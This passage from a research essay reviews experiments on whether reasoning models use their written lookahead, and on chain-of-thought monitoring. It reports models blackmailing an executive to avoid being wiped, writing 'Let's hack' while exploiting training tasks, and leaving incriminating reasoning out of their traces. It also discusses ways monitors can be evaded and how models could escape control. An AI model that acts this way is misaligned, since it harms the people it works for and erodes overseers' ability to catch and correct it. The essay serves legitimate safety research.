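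The 85% limit may also have removed some of the most interesting turns, because an edit exceeds the limit when most of the trace is about one move, and a model is likely to have written its longest lines in those traces. Excluding them is sensible, since the edit would have left almost none of the trace, but the results may not apply to turns on which the model searched mainly one candidate move.

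Finally, the researchers counted only changes of move, so they would have missed smaller changes in probability. If deleting a deep line lowers the probability of the chosen move from 0.90 to 0.60, the model still plays that move at temperature 0, and the line appears to have no effect. In the terms used earlier for activations, the model would have used the information, but the information would not have been decisive. Researchers could detect these smaller effects in open models, where they can read the probability of each candidate move directly.

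### A test on turns where depth matters

On many turns, deep and shallow evaluation favour the same move. If (3,4) looks best both before and after considering Black's replies, deleting the replies should not change the choice, even for a model that searches perfectly. Including such turns lowers the average change rate and makes deep text look less important than it may be.

A sharper test would use only turns on which the two evaluations disagree. On these turns, one move (A) looks better at first, but another (B) is better once the opponent's replies are considered. In the invented trace, A is (2,4) and B is (3,4). The trace should include a correct line of play that refutes A and examine the best reply to B, so that B doesn't look good merely because the model overlooked that reply. The refutation should depend on something that isn't obvious from a quick look at the board, such as a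 reply that creates two threats. A conventional search program could check these conditions.

The tournament already contains 1,748 suitable turns, about 134 per model, on which exactly one of the two rules predicted the move. Researchers should select turns by whether the rules disagree, regardless of what the model played, because choosing only turns on which it played B would make any disturbance look like a return to A. With about 134 turns per model, a difference of 15 percentage points would be clearly larger than chance variation. Researchers could also construct more positions.

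For each turn, they would delete the final decision and compare five versions of the trace. The first would keep both the refuting line and the verdict on A, the second would delete only the refuting line, the third would delete only the verdict, and the fourth would delete both. The fifth would also delete both, but the model would continue writing before it chose. The table shows the move that each hypothesis predicts in most cases.

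| Hypothesis | Both kept | Line deleted | Verdict deleted | Both deleted | Both deleted, model writes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows its first impression and ignores the line | A | A | A | A | A |
| The line produces the verdict, which decides the move | B | B | A | A | A |
| The verdict decides the move but does not come from the line | B | B | A | A | B |
| The model acts on the line and ignores the verdict | B | A | B | A | A |
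| Either the line or the verdict is enough | B | B | B | A | A |
| The model works out the reply without the text | B | B | B | B | B |

Chen and colleagues deleted deep text from a finished trace, which corresponds to comparing the first two columns. Five of the six hypotheses predict no change between these columns. Only the model that acts on the line and ignores the verdict would switch from B to A. The other columns separate the remaining hypotheses, and only the last shows whether the deep line produced the verdict.

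Based on the existing fits, the first row is the best guess for most turns, but the pattern may differ between models and between turns of the same model. It would therefore be most useful to report the share of turns that match each pattern. As a control, making the same edits to an irrelevant paragraph of similar length would show how often a cut changes the move regardless of what it removes.

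Researchers could also alter the line instead of deleting it. In the invented trace, they could write that Black's block creates only one threat, which White can stop, and remove the verdict. A model should then switch to (2,4) if and only if it acts on the line. The edited trace would be as long and fluent as the original, so a gap in the text could not explain the switch. But the new sentence would be false, and a model that checked it against the board might reject it.

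The fifth version of the trace is the hardest to run because a model that is free to write may find Black's refutation again and so restore the line that the researchers deleted. One continuation per turn would not be enough to tell what the line contributes. The researchers would need many continuations, sorted by whether the refutation came back. Even then, the continuations with the refutation might differ in other ways from those without it.

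## Resampling, truncation and early readout of answers

Other researchers have tested whether written reasoning affects an answer at all, without separating deep text from shallow text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one set of these tests, which predates models trained to reason at length. A chat model with 175 billion parameters wrote about four sentences of reasoning before answering each multiple-choice question, drawn from eight collections.

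### Four early tests

The first test cut off the trace after each sentence and prompted the model for an immediate answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence, it did not need the rest to reach it. In the second test, another model wrote a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. If the answer stays the same, it may not depend on the trace, or the model may have corrected the mistake.

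On algebra word problems, the full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three collections of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, but the model could already answer 82% to 96% of those questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. Answers to logic questions depended on the trace second most, yet reasoning raised accuracy on them only from 42% to 43%.

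Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to examine why reasoning improves accuracy. When they replaced the trace with rows of dots, accuracy did not rise, so the extra computation alone could not explain the gain. When another model reworded the beginning of the trace and the original model continued from there, accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against the idea that the exact wording encodes hidden, useful information.

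Greenblatt found that adding meaningless numbers after a question helps recent models, so the result for dots no longer holds for the strongest ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses filler differently, replacing the whole trace with a single "...". If the answer changes, it counts the trace as faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its answer. Because this removes both the content and nearly all the extra computation, it tests whether the answer depends on the trace, but not which of the two it depends on.

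Lanham and colleagues' finding about model size has held up better. On seven of the eight collections, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, reasoning changed fewer answers when the models were larger and when the sums were easier. Models seem to depend on their written reasoning mainly when they can't answer without it.

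### Letting the model continue

Forcing an early answer can miss the sentence that matters most. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examines a trace in which a model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model was on course to answer 20 until its thirteenth sentence, which introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first. That conversion eventually led it to 19.

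If researchers stop the model right after that sentence, it can't give the right answer yet, because it has only announced a calculation. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let it continue. They go back to the point just before a sentence and have the model write the rest of the trace 100 times, then do the same from just after the sentence. In the first set, the model sometimes writes much the same sentence again, so they keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. They then compare the final answers:

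importance(*S*ᵢ) = D_KL [ p(*A*′ | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ) ‖ p(*A*) ].

Here *S*ᵢ is the original sentence, *T*ᵢ is its replacement, and *A* and *A*′ are the final answers with the original and with the replacement. The sign ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning, according to a separate model that compares them. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are:

D_KL [ p ‖ q ] = Σ p(*a*) ln [ p(*a*) / q(*a*) ].

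As an invented example, suppose every continuation ends in the answer 19 or 20. The share ending in 19 is 90% when the sentence is present and 30% when the model writes something else. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. If the sentence made no difference, its importance would be 0.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. By this measure, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When importance was measured with forced answers, calculations ranked highest. Both results can be right, because a plan can determine which calculation the model does, and that calculation then produces the answer.

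Resampling a sentence estimates its total effect, because the model also rewrites everything after it, including any later conclusions that depended on it. The method compares the sentence with whatever the model would otherwise have written there, not with leaving the sentence out. To measure direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. Across pairs of sentences, these direct effects correlated only weakly with the resampling effects (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some of the disagreement is noise, but a sentence can evidently have a large total effect without a large direct one.

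Deep text could therefore still have mattered in the board games, where the deletions by Chen and colleagues measured little more than the direct effect. The maths results don't show that it did, because a plan for a calculation is different from a simulated reply by an opponent.

Bogdan and colleagues also chose maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On a problem it always solves, every sentence would have an importance near zero, even if the model needed to reason, because it could reach the answer through different reasoning. A low score therefore shows that the model doesn't need that particular sentence, though it may still need a reasoning trace.

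### When a deleted idea comes back

If sentence 13 had not introduced the idea of converting the number, sentence 15 might have. Sentence 13 would then look unimportant even if the idea was essential. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this with a resilience score. They regenerate the trace from a sentence onwards and look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, they regenerate from there and look again. The score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

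They then measure importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

importance++(*S*ᵢ) = D_KL [ p(*A*′ | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for all *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ p(*A*) ].

This measures the importance of an idea rather than that of a single statement of it, but the continuations without the idea may also differ in other ways.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario in which models sometimes commit blackmail. The model plays an AI assistant with access to a company's emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

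Sentences about self-preservation, such as one saying that survival comes before ethics, were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 53%. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and affected the outcome more. The simpler measure, which did not allow for removed ideas returning, had given all types of sentence roughly equal importance.

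Self-preservation may still influence the models' behaviour despite the low score. The prompt tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so the motive may be at work whether or not the model writes it down. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say that activations may contain something the text does not. They do show that a stated reason can have almost no effect on the action it appears to explain.

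### Text the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in another context. These had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers then had the model generate many next sentences and picked one with the desired meaning. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

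The models ignored handwritten sentences in 24.5% of blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for their own sentences. They changed their plan at much closer rates (64.7% and 67.4%), so the immediate reaction explains only part of the gap. Some models may change course briefly and then return to the original plan. A model's own sentences may also refer more specifically to the situation.

So when an inserted sentence has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. This applies to Lanham and colleagues' test with mistakes, where the model continued from an error that another model had written. It applies less directly to the board-game deletions, which left the models almost no room to return to the original plan in writing.

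### Reading the answer partway through

Resampling every sentence of a long trace takes a lot of compute. Many recent studies instead measure how early the final answer can be predicted. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this at successive points in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe that combines activations from all the tokens so far, forced the model to answer, and had another language model read the text and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

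The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall. On these, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the reader could identify the answer only later. The harder questions came from GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. On these, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved along the trace. The table shows the average difference between how fast the reader's accuracy rose and how fast each other method's did. A value near zero means that the rates were similar.

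| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. In one trace, the probe was more than 90% confident from the start about what "New World Order" meant, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Smaller DeepSeek models showed less performative reasoning, which is consistent with the earlier results on size.

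Later reasoning might still have changed an answer that researchers could predict early. Checking a correct sum leaves the answer the same, but the check would have caught a mistake if there had been one. In another trace from the study, on a question about Python, the probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer that would have been right for an older version of the language. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

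Boppana and colleagues also looked at steps where a model backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 DeepSeek traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the others. They conclude that such steps reflect real uncertainty, which seems right on average. But the rate in the confident traces was still almost half as high, so a single "wait" is weak evidence that the model might change its mind. The researchers also did not find a consistent link between when these steps occurred and when the probe's prediction changed.

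A probe might also detect something other than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain that name. The paper tested a small Qwen model on artificial puzzles, at points where it was about to name a wrong candidate for the first time. A probe for the next name was right 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

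Han and colleagues found the opposite order when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with the same kind of probe as Boppana and colleagues. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, even before it had mentioned any. The early predictions on MMLU therefore probably don't come from the probe detecting which option the model is about to mention. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show what caused the reversal, and neither shows when a model can no longer change its answer.

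### Answers fixed in advance and answers that reasoning changes

Forcing an answer after every sentence shows whether the model's preferred answer changes during its reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's preferred answer changed on only 32% of questions, averaged over several kinds of task. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When it had to choose a tool from a list, its choice almost never changed. But on multiple-choice and maths questions, the forced answer also switched briefly and then back about three times per trace, so any single reading is unreliable.

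For tool use, there is also causal evidence of early decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Steering the activations changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. This suggests that an early leaning can shape the decision, but it does not rule out a role for the written reasoning, since the leaning might have influenced the reasoning, which might then have led to the choice.

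The evidence about reasoning models in general is more limited. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could predict and steer early answers in ordinary chat models. In the one reasoning model they tested, prediction partly worked, but steering rarely changed the answer.

Macar and colleagues tested more directly whether text can carry an influence that it never mentions. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each question, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from each question, added the beginning of the trace after it, and had the model continue 100 times.

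The model chose the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was included. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Since the new prompt contained no hint, the hint's influence must have come through the text of the trace. The hint had biased many small steps, and those steps affected the answer, so the model had not simply fixed an answer and written irrelevant reasoning around it. Models given a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

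In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) focused on traces in which reasoning did change the answer. They excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and traces that did not greatly raise its confidence in the right answer. When they forced the model to answer after each sentence of the remaining traces, its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

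Gemma 4 26B typically reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, some traces went through other answers that the model held with high confidence and then abandoned. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer. This is good evidence that models revise their answers during written reasoning, but because of the selection, it can't show how often they do. Datta and colleagues' 32% is a better estimate of that frequency for one small model, though it also depends on how many of the questions are easy.

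Scalena and colleagues describe the text after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this by changing some of the numbers in traces that GPT-OSS-20B had written for competition maths problems. Each cell shows how often the model kept its original answer.

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
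| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text matters more than the later text, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed the later numbers, they left the earlier text intact, and it was enough to produce the answer. When they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed the later text, which might have helped the model recover. The model does not ignore the later text, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of answers.

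Other models also write a great deal after reaching an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after the point at which the model, when forced to answer early, first gave the same answer as it did at the end. Much of this text may be unnecessary. On the easier questions, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their probe reached 95% confidence, and the model kept 97% of its accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. But the lost accuracy may include the cases in which further checking would have corrected a mistake.

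### Models that can see their whole search

These studies all concern answers to questions, where it is often unclear whether a trace contains a search. Kang and colleagues made the search explicit by training a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write out each position it tried in a puzzle and then state a plan. The puzzles were Blocks World, grid navigation and Sokoban. The model learned first from the records of a conventional search program and then by trial and error, with a reward for solving puzzles in fewer steps.

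For comparison, they trained the same language model to score possible moves using only the current position and the goal, whereas the first model could use everything it had tried so far. A conventional program used the scores to decide which position to explore next. Each cell in the table gives the share of puzzles solved, followed by the average number of positions explored.

| Method | Blocks World | Navigation | Sokoban |
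|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the current position only | 99.8%, 8.6 | 100%, 17.0 | 99.1%, 64.1 |
| Written history | 97.3%, 8.3 | 94.9%, 14.8 | 85.9%, 63.5 |
| Written history with links | 100%, 7.3 | 100%, 14.3 | 89.6%, 52.8 |

With an ordinary written history, the model explored slightly fewer positions but solved fewer puzzles. Kang and colleagues suspected that it had trouble following this history. When a trace returns to an earlier position, it usually doesn't show which one. They therefore numbered the positions and had the model write the number of the position each new step continued from. With these links, the model explored fewer positions than the conventional search in all three puzzles and matched or beat its success rate in two.

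The remaining gap in Sokoban arises because the language model has to work out the result of each move itself and can make mistakes, while the conventional program always works it out correctly. When the researchers prevented the model with links from making illegal moves, it solved 98.9% of the Sokoban puzzles and still explored fewer positions than the program.

Kang and colleagues also counted failures in which the trace contained a route to the goal but the model stated a wrong plan. Without links, such failures made up 71% of all failures in Sokoban and 94% in navigation. Estimated from these shares and the success rates, the model stated a correct plan about 98% of the time in Blocks World, 95% in navigation and 90% in Sokoban once its search had found one. With links, the Sokoban figure rises to about 95%.

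These results do more to limit than to support the claim that models don't use their written search. A model that usually turns a route in its trace into a correct plan is very probably using the trace, although Kang and colleagues did not test this by deleting the search. The failures do support one of Chen and colleagues' explanations for the myopic moves, that models have trouble connecting a result deep in a long text to the choice it is relevant to.

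The puzzles are only partly comparable to four-in-a-row because they have no opponent. The model only has to find one route that works, whereas a player has to compare the best replies to several moves. Kang and colleagues also trained their model to search in a fixed format, while the models in the tournament wrote ordinary prose. To test whether the same change helps in games, researchers could train a model to label each reply with the move it answers. If the change helped, the full-tree rule should predict the model's moves better than it did in the tournament.

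## What the tests mean for trusting reasoning traces

If a forward pass can look only a few steps ahead, a model has to work out longer plans in its written reasoning, where the people overseeing it can read them. But the models that played four-in-a-row wrote out lines of play that barely affected their moves, so a trace can make a decision look more carefully considered than it was.

The limit on planning within a forward pass means that the necessary steps of a hard plan must appear somewhere in the reasoning trace, but the trace may also contain text that wasn't necessary.

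### Four ways to misread a trace

Lookahead can be written or unwritten, and in either form the model may or may not use it. Each combination invites a different mistake.

Written lookahead that the model uses is the most trustworthy kind. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen models to write down the path back from the target, the models solved graphs twenty steps deep. None came close to that depth without writing, so their answers must have depended on the text. Even then, the trace may not mention everything that influenced the answer. In Macar and colleagues' experiment with hints, a professor's opinion influenced the answer through the text, even though the text never mentioned the opinion.

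A model can also write lookahead and not use it. In a four-in-a-row trace, the model might write that Black would block at (2,5) and White would then build a line elsewhere, but pick its move by how the board looks right after that move. A reader would naturally conclude that the model chose the move because it held up against Black's reply, and would expect a different move if Black had a stronger one. Chen and colleagues warn that oversight based on traces alone may miss the process that drives behaviour.

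Lookahead that a model doesn't write down can also affect its choice. With written reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 beat chance on graphs seven steps deep. Someone who saw only one of its answers might think the model had guessed or used a rule of thumb based on the nearest links. Similarly, in a longer task, a reader could wrongly conclude from a short trace that the model had acted without planning.

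Finally, a model can hold information about the future that it neither writes down nor uses, such as the rhyme information that Ma and Rui found at the newline in Qwen3-32B. Someone reading the text might conclude that the model didn't have this information.

Few overseers can run the interventions needed to find out whether a model used its lookahead in a given decision. An overseer who misses an unwritten plan may let a harmful action through, and one who overrates a written plan may take a list of an action's risks as evidence that the agent weighed them.

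### The case for reading traces

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces may be worth monitoring. On some tasks, models can't finish without writing out their reasoning, which serves as their working memory. On others, they don't need to write it out but tend to do so anyway. Monitoring is more dependable on the first kind of task, because a model that has learned it is being watched might stop writing out reasoning it doesn't need.

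The argument from necessity also depends on which harms people worry about. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself to escape its developer's control, probably require planning ahead and avoiding detection. If so, a model would have to reason at length to cause them, and much of that reasoning would be in the trace. The star-graph results fit this argument. Xu and colleagues suggest that if similar limits hold for other kinds of reasoning, a model will use deep strategies only if someone teaches them explicitly or the model writes them out.

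In practice, when models exploit flaws in their training tasks, their traces often contain explicit statements such as "Let's hack". According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading traces can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. Korbak and colleagues say they don't know how much of this success arises because models need to write out their reasoning, and how much because they tend to do so even when they don't need to.

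A model needs written reasoning more for the steps of a plan than for its purpose. On a deep star graph, the model has to write out the route, but the prompt supplies the target, so choosing it takes no reasoning. Choosing a harmful aim might also take very little reasoning, and each step towards it could look like ordinary work. Korbak and colleagues accept that even on a hard task, the model might write out only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its activations. Some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning, especially as people trust models with more high-stakes tasks.

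### What changed in 2026

The latest measurements weaken the argument from necessity. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. Its evidence includes the jump from six minutes to forty on maths problems solved without written working.

The institute also tested how well models can control what they write. 凤凰网 reported that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. All of these tests gave the model an explicit instruction, and the institute has no figures on how often models control their writing this way in ordinary use.

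OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what affects a model's ability to reason without writing and its ability to control its trace. Models that predicted text better after their initial training, as measured by perplexity, also reasoned better without writing. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without writing. Control over the trace can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and with training on text written by other models.

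If better text prediction brings more unwritten reasoning, then improving models will make the problem worse. Developers can decide against an architecture that hides reasoning, but they are unlikely to stop making their models better at predicting text. The researchers conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces.

Korbak and colleagues also call both quantities imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its working, and a model that can control its trace may not use that ability. In their terms, the first quantity indicates how far the need to write out reasoning is shrinking, and the second indicates how easily a model could override its habit of doing so.

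Earlier work by OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning traces. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that a model with more control over its trace revealed less on several tests, even without any instruction to hide its reasoning.

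GPT-6 Astra shows the trend in a released model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra's traces tend to be shorter and often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Some are almost empty. OpenAI said it was confident that architecture changes had not caused the decline, which accompanied the model's greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. If that is right, the looped layers that Kahn reported are not the main explanation.

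Despite this evidence, the institute still considers monitoring traces valuable, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 position paper who later worked at OpenAI, said that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now".

The most obvious substitute is to read the activations. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reason in text with models that replace the text with a few internal states. Monitors had to detect whether a model had relied on a hint when answering maths problems and other questions. Their success depended more on the task and on their access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote its reasoning down. That is encouraging for developers,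 who can inspect activations, but it doesn't help an outsider who sees only text.

### An unused line can still be evidence

A sentence in a reasoning trace can be useful to a monitor even if deleting it would not change the model's action. Much of the debate about traces overlooks this and treats text that did not cause the action as useless for monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This definition does not require the text to have caused the action.

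Suppose a coding agent writes that a shortcut will break the customer's backups, then takes the shortcut. Even if deleting that sentence wouldn't change what the agent does next, an investigator who reads it learns that the agent had identified the consequence, which makes an innocent oversight much less likely. Similarly, when a model playing four-in-a-row writes down the reply that refutes its move and plays the move anyway, the trace shows that it can find the opponent's best reply, so failing to see that reply doesn't explain the bad move.

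Some invented numbers show how far the two can come apart. Suppose an agent misbehaves on 2% of its tasks, and a certain kind of remark appears in 60% of the traces where it misbehaves and 1% of the others. The chance that the agent has misbehaved, given that the remark appears, is

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.55.

Seeing the remark raises the probability of misbehaviour from 2% to 55%, even if deleting it would never change an action. A monitor that flagged only this remark would miss 40% of the misbehaviour, and nearly half of its alarms would be false. It could still be worth running, because, as Korbak and colleagues note, a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where it is easy to have the model try again.

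A sentence in a reasoning trace can't explain an action it didn't influence. In the blackmail experiments, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the models went through with the blackmail. Such sentences would still be a sensible reason to inspect a trace. But if a developer concluded that self-preservation had driven the blackmail and trained the model to stop writing about it, the training might remove the warning sign without changing the behaviour. The sentences may not even be a useful warning, because Macar and colleagues chose traces that ended in blackmail, and such sentences might be just as common in traces that did not.

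The reverse also happens, as with the hint that had its effect through the text without appearing in it. Deletion tests and monitoring tests therefore measure different things, and a good result on one can't replace the other. Korbak and colleagues recommend separate measurements, including how readable traces are, how well models reason without them, whether changing a trace changes the output, and how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in realistic tasks. They also suggest checking whether the words a monitor treats as important are the ones that matter inside the model.

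### Why outsiders can't repeat the deletion tests

Access to full traces, which Chen and colleagues lacked for the leading commercial models, depends on the company. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes what three of them provide:

| Company | What users can see of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, depending on the setting |
| OpenAI | Summaries only |
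| Google | Full text in its own console, but only an encoded signature for programs that use the model |

Anthropic's full-text setting may not cover every model, given that Chen and colleagues could not get complete traces from Claude Opus 4.1.

For a deletion test, researchers need the exact text that the model wrote and a way to return an edited version to the model as its own reasoning. A summary won't work, because deleting a sentence about the opponent's reply from the summary leaves the reply in the original trace. Researchers could give the model the edited summary as its reasoning, but they would then be testing text that the model didn't write, which Macar and colleagues found can have much less influence than the model's own sentences. With only a summary, users also can't tell whether the model never wrote down a line of lookahead or the summary left it out.

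Even reasoning summaries may be missing. The Stack reports that when the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra through the standard API, up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

Companies have reasons besides secrecy for showing users summaries instead of full traces. *Beyond Training* describes OpenAI's summaries as a deliberate safety choice. Korbak and colleagues point out that if users could read full traces, developers would come under legal and reputational pressure to train the traces to look safe, which could make them less informative. They make no recommendation on whether to show full traces, but they do recommend that developers publish measurements of monitorability when they release a model. Developers could include results from deletion and resampling tests, since they can edit the full traces, or give outside testers private access to run those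 tests.

### Rewarding models for using what they write

Chen and colleagues propose rewarding models for acting on deep lookahead. They expect this to improve play and make traces more faithful and easier to monitor. Whether it would depends on exactly what earns the reward.

The simplest version would reward a model whenever its move agrees with minimax over the tree in its own trace. In the earlier worked example, minimax favours B because of one strong reply to A. The model could earn the reward by playing B, or by playing A and leaving that reply out of the trace, so that the tree supports the move it was going to play anyway.

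Before training, the trace would have shown a reader what was wrong with A. After training, the trace would agree better with the move but reveal less. Adding a reward for winning would discourage the omission, but only in games where the opponent found the reply.

Korbak and colleagues raise this concern about any training that acts directly on the trace. When training rewards only the final output, the trace has to help produce a good output but doesn't have to look good itself. Rewarding short, well-argued or inoffensive reasoning can train the model to write text that departs from how it reached its decision. Korbak and colleagues don't reject such training altogether, because it might also lead models to reason more safely. They think a large gain in alignment could sometimes justify a small loss of monitorability.

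The pressure can also be indirect. If developers keep changing the training until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may select models whose traces don't trigger it. I expect deletion tests to have the same problem. If a developer kept adjusting a model until deletions changed its moves, the test would no longer be an independent check on whether the model used its reasoning.

Another approach is to leave the text alone and reward good moves in positions where the shallow and deep evaluations disagree. A model could then succeed by acting on the replies it writes about, which is what Chen and colleagues want. But it could also learn to recognise dangerous replies within a forward pass, which would improve its play without making its trace more informative.

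Researchers could instead alter a written line during training and reward the model for changing its move to match. It would be harder for the model to earn this reward by leaving things out, because the researchers control the text. But the model could learn to follow whatever is written in its trace. If it often mispredicts positions several moves ahead, it would then follow its own mistakes.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied to activations. The reward needs no examples labelled as good or bad behaviour and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested. Each model's traces had earlier become less monitorable, in one case through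 training that compressed its reasoning, in another through training against a monitor, and in the third through training on artificial documents.

Applying the same training to models with no such damage made their traces more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses from them. This is the best evidence so far that training on traces doesn't have to make them less revealing.

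This training might not solve the problem that Chen and colleagues found. A trace that ends "I'll play (3,4)" fully reveals the model's move, whether or not the model used any of the analysis above it. A reward for information about the output could therefore favour clear conclusions over lookahead that the model acts on. Researchers could test this by training a four-in-a-row player this way and repeating the deletion test on positions kept out of training, letting the model continue writing after each deletion. If removing a refutation and its verdict still did not change the move, the training would have made the traces clearer without making the model use its lookahead.
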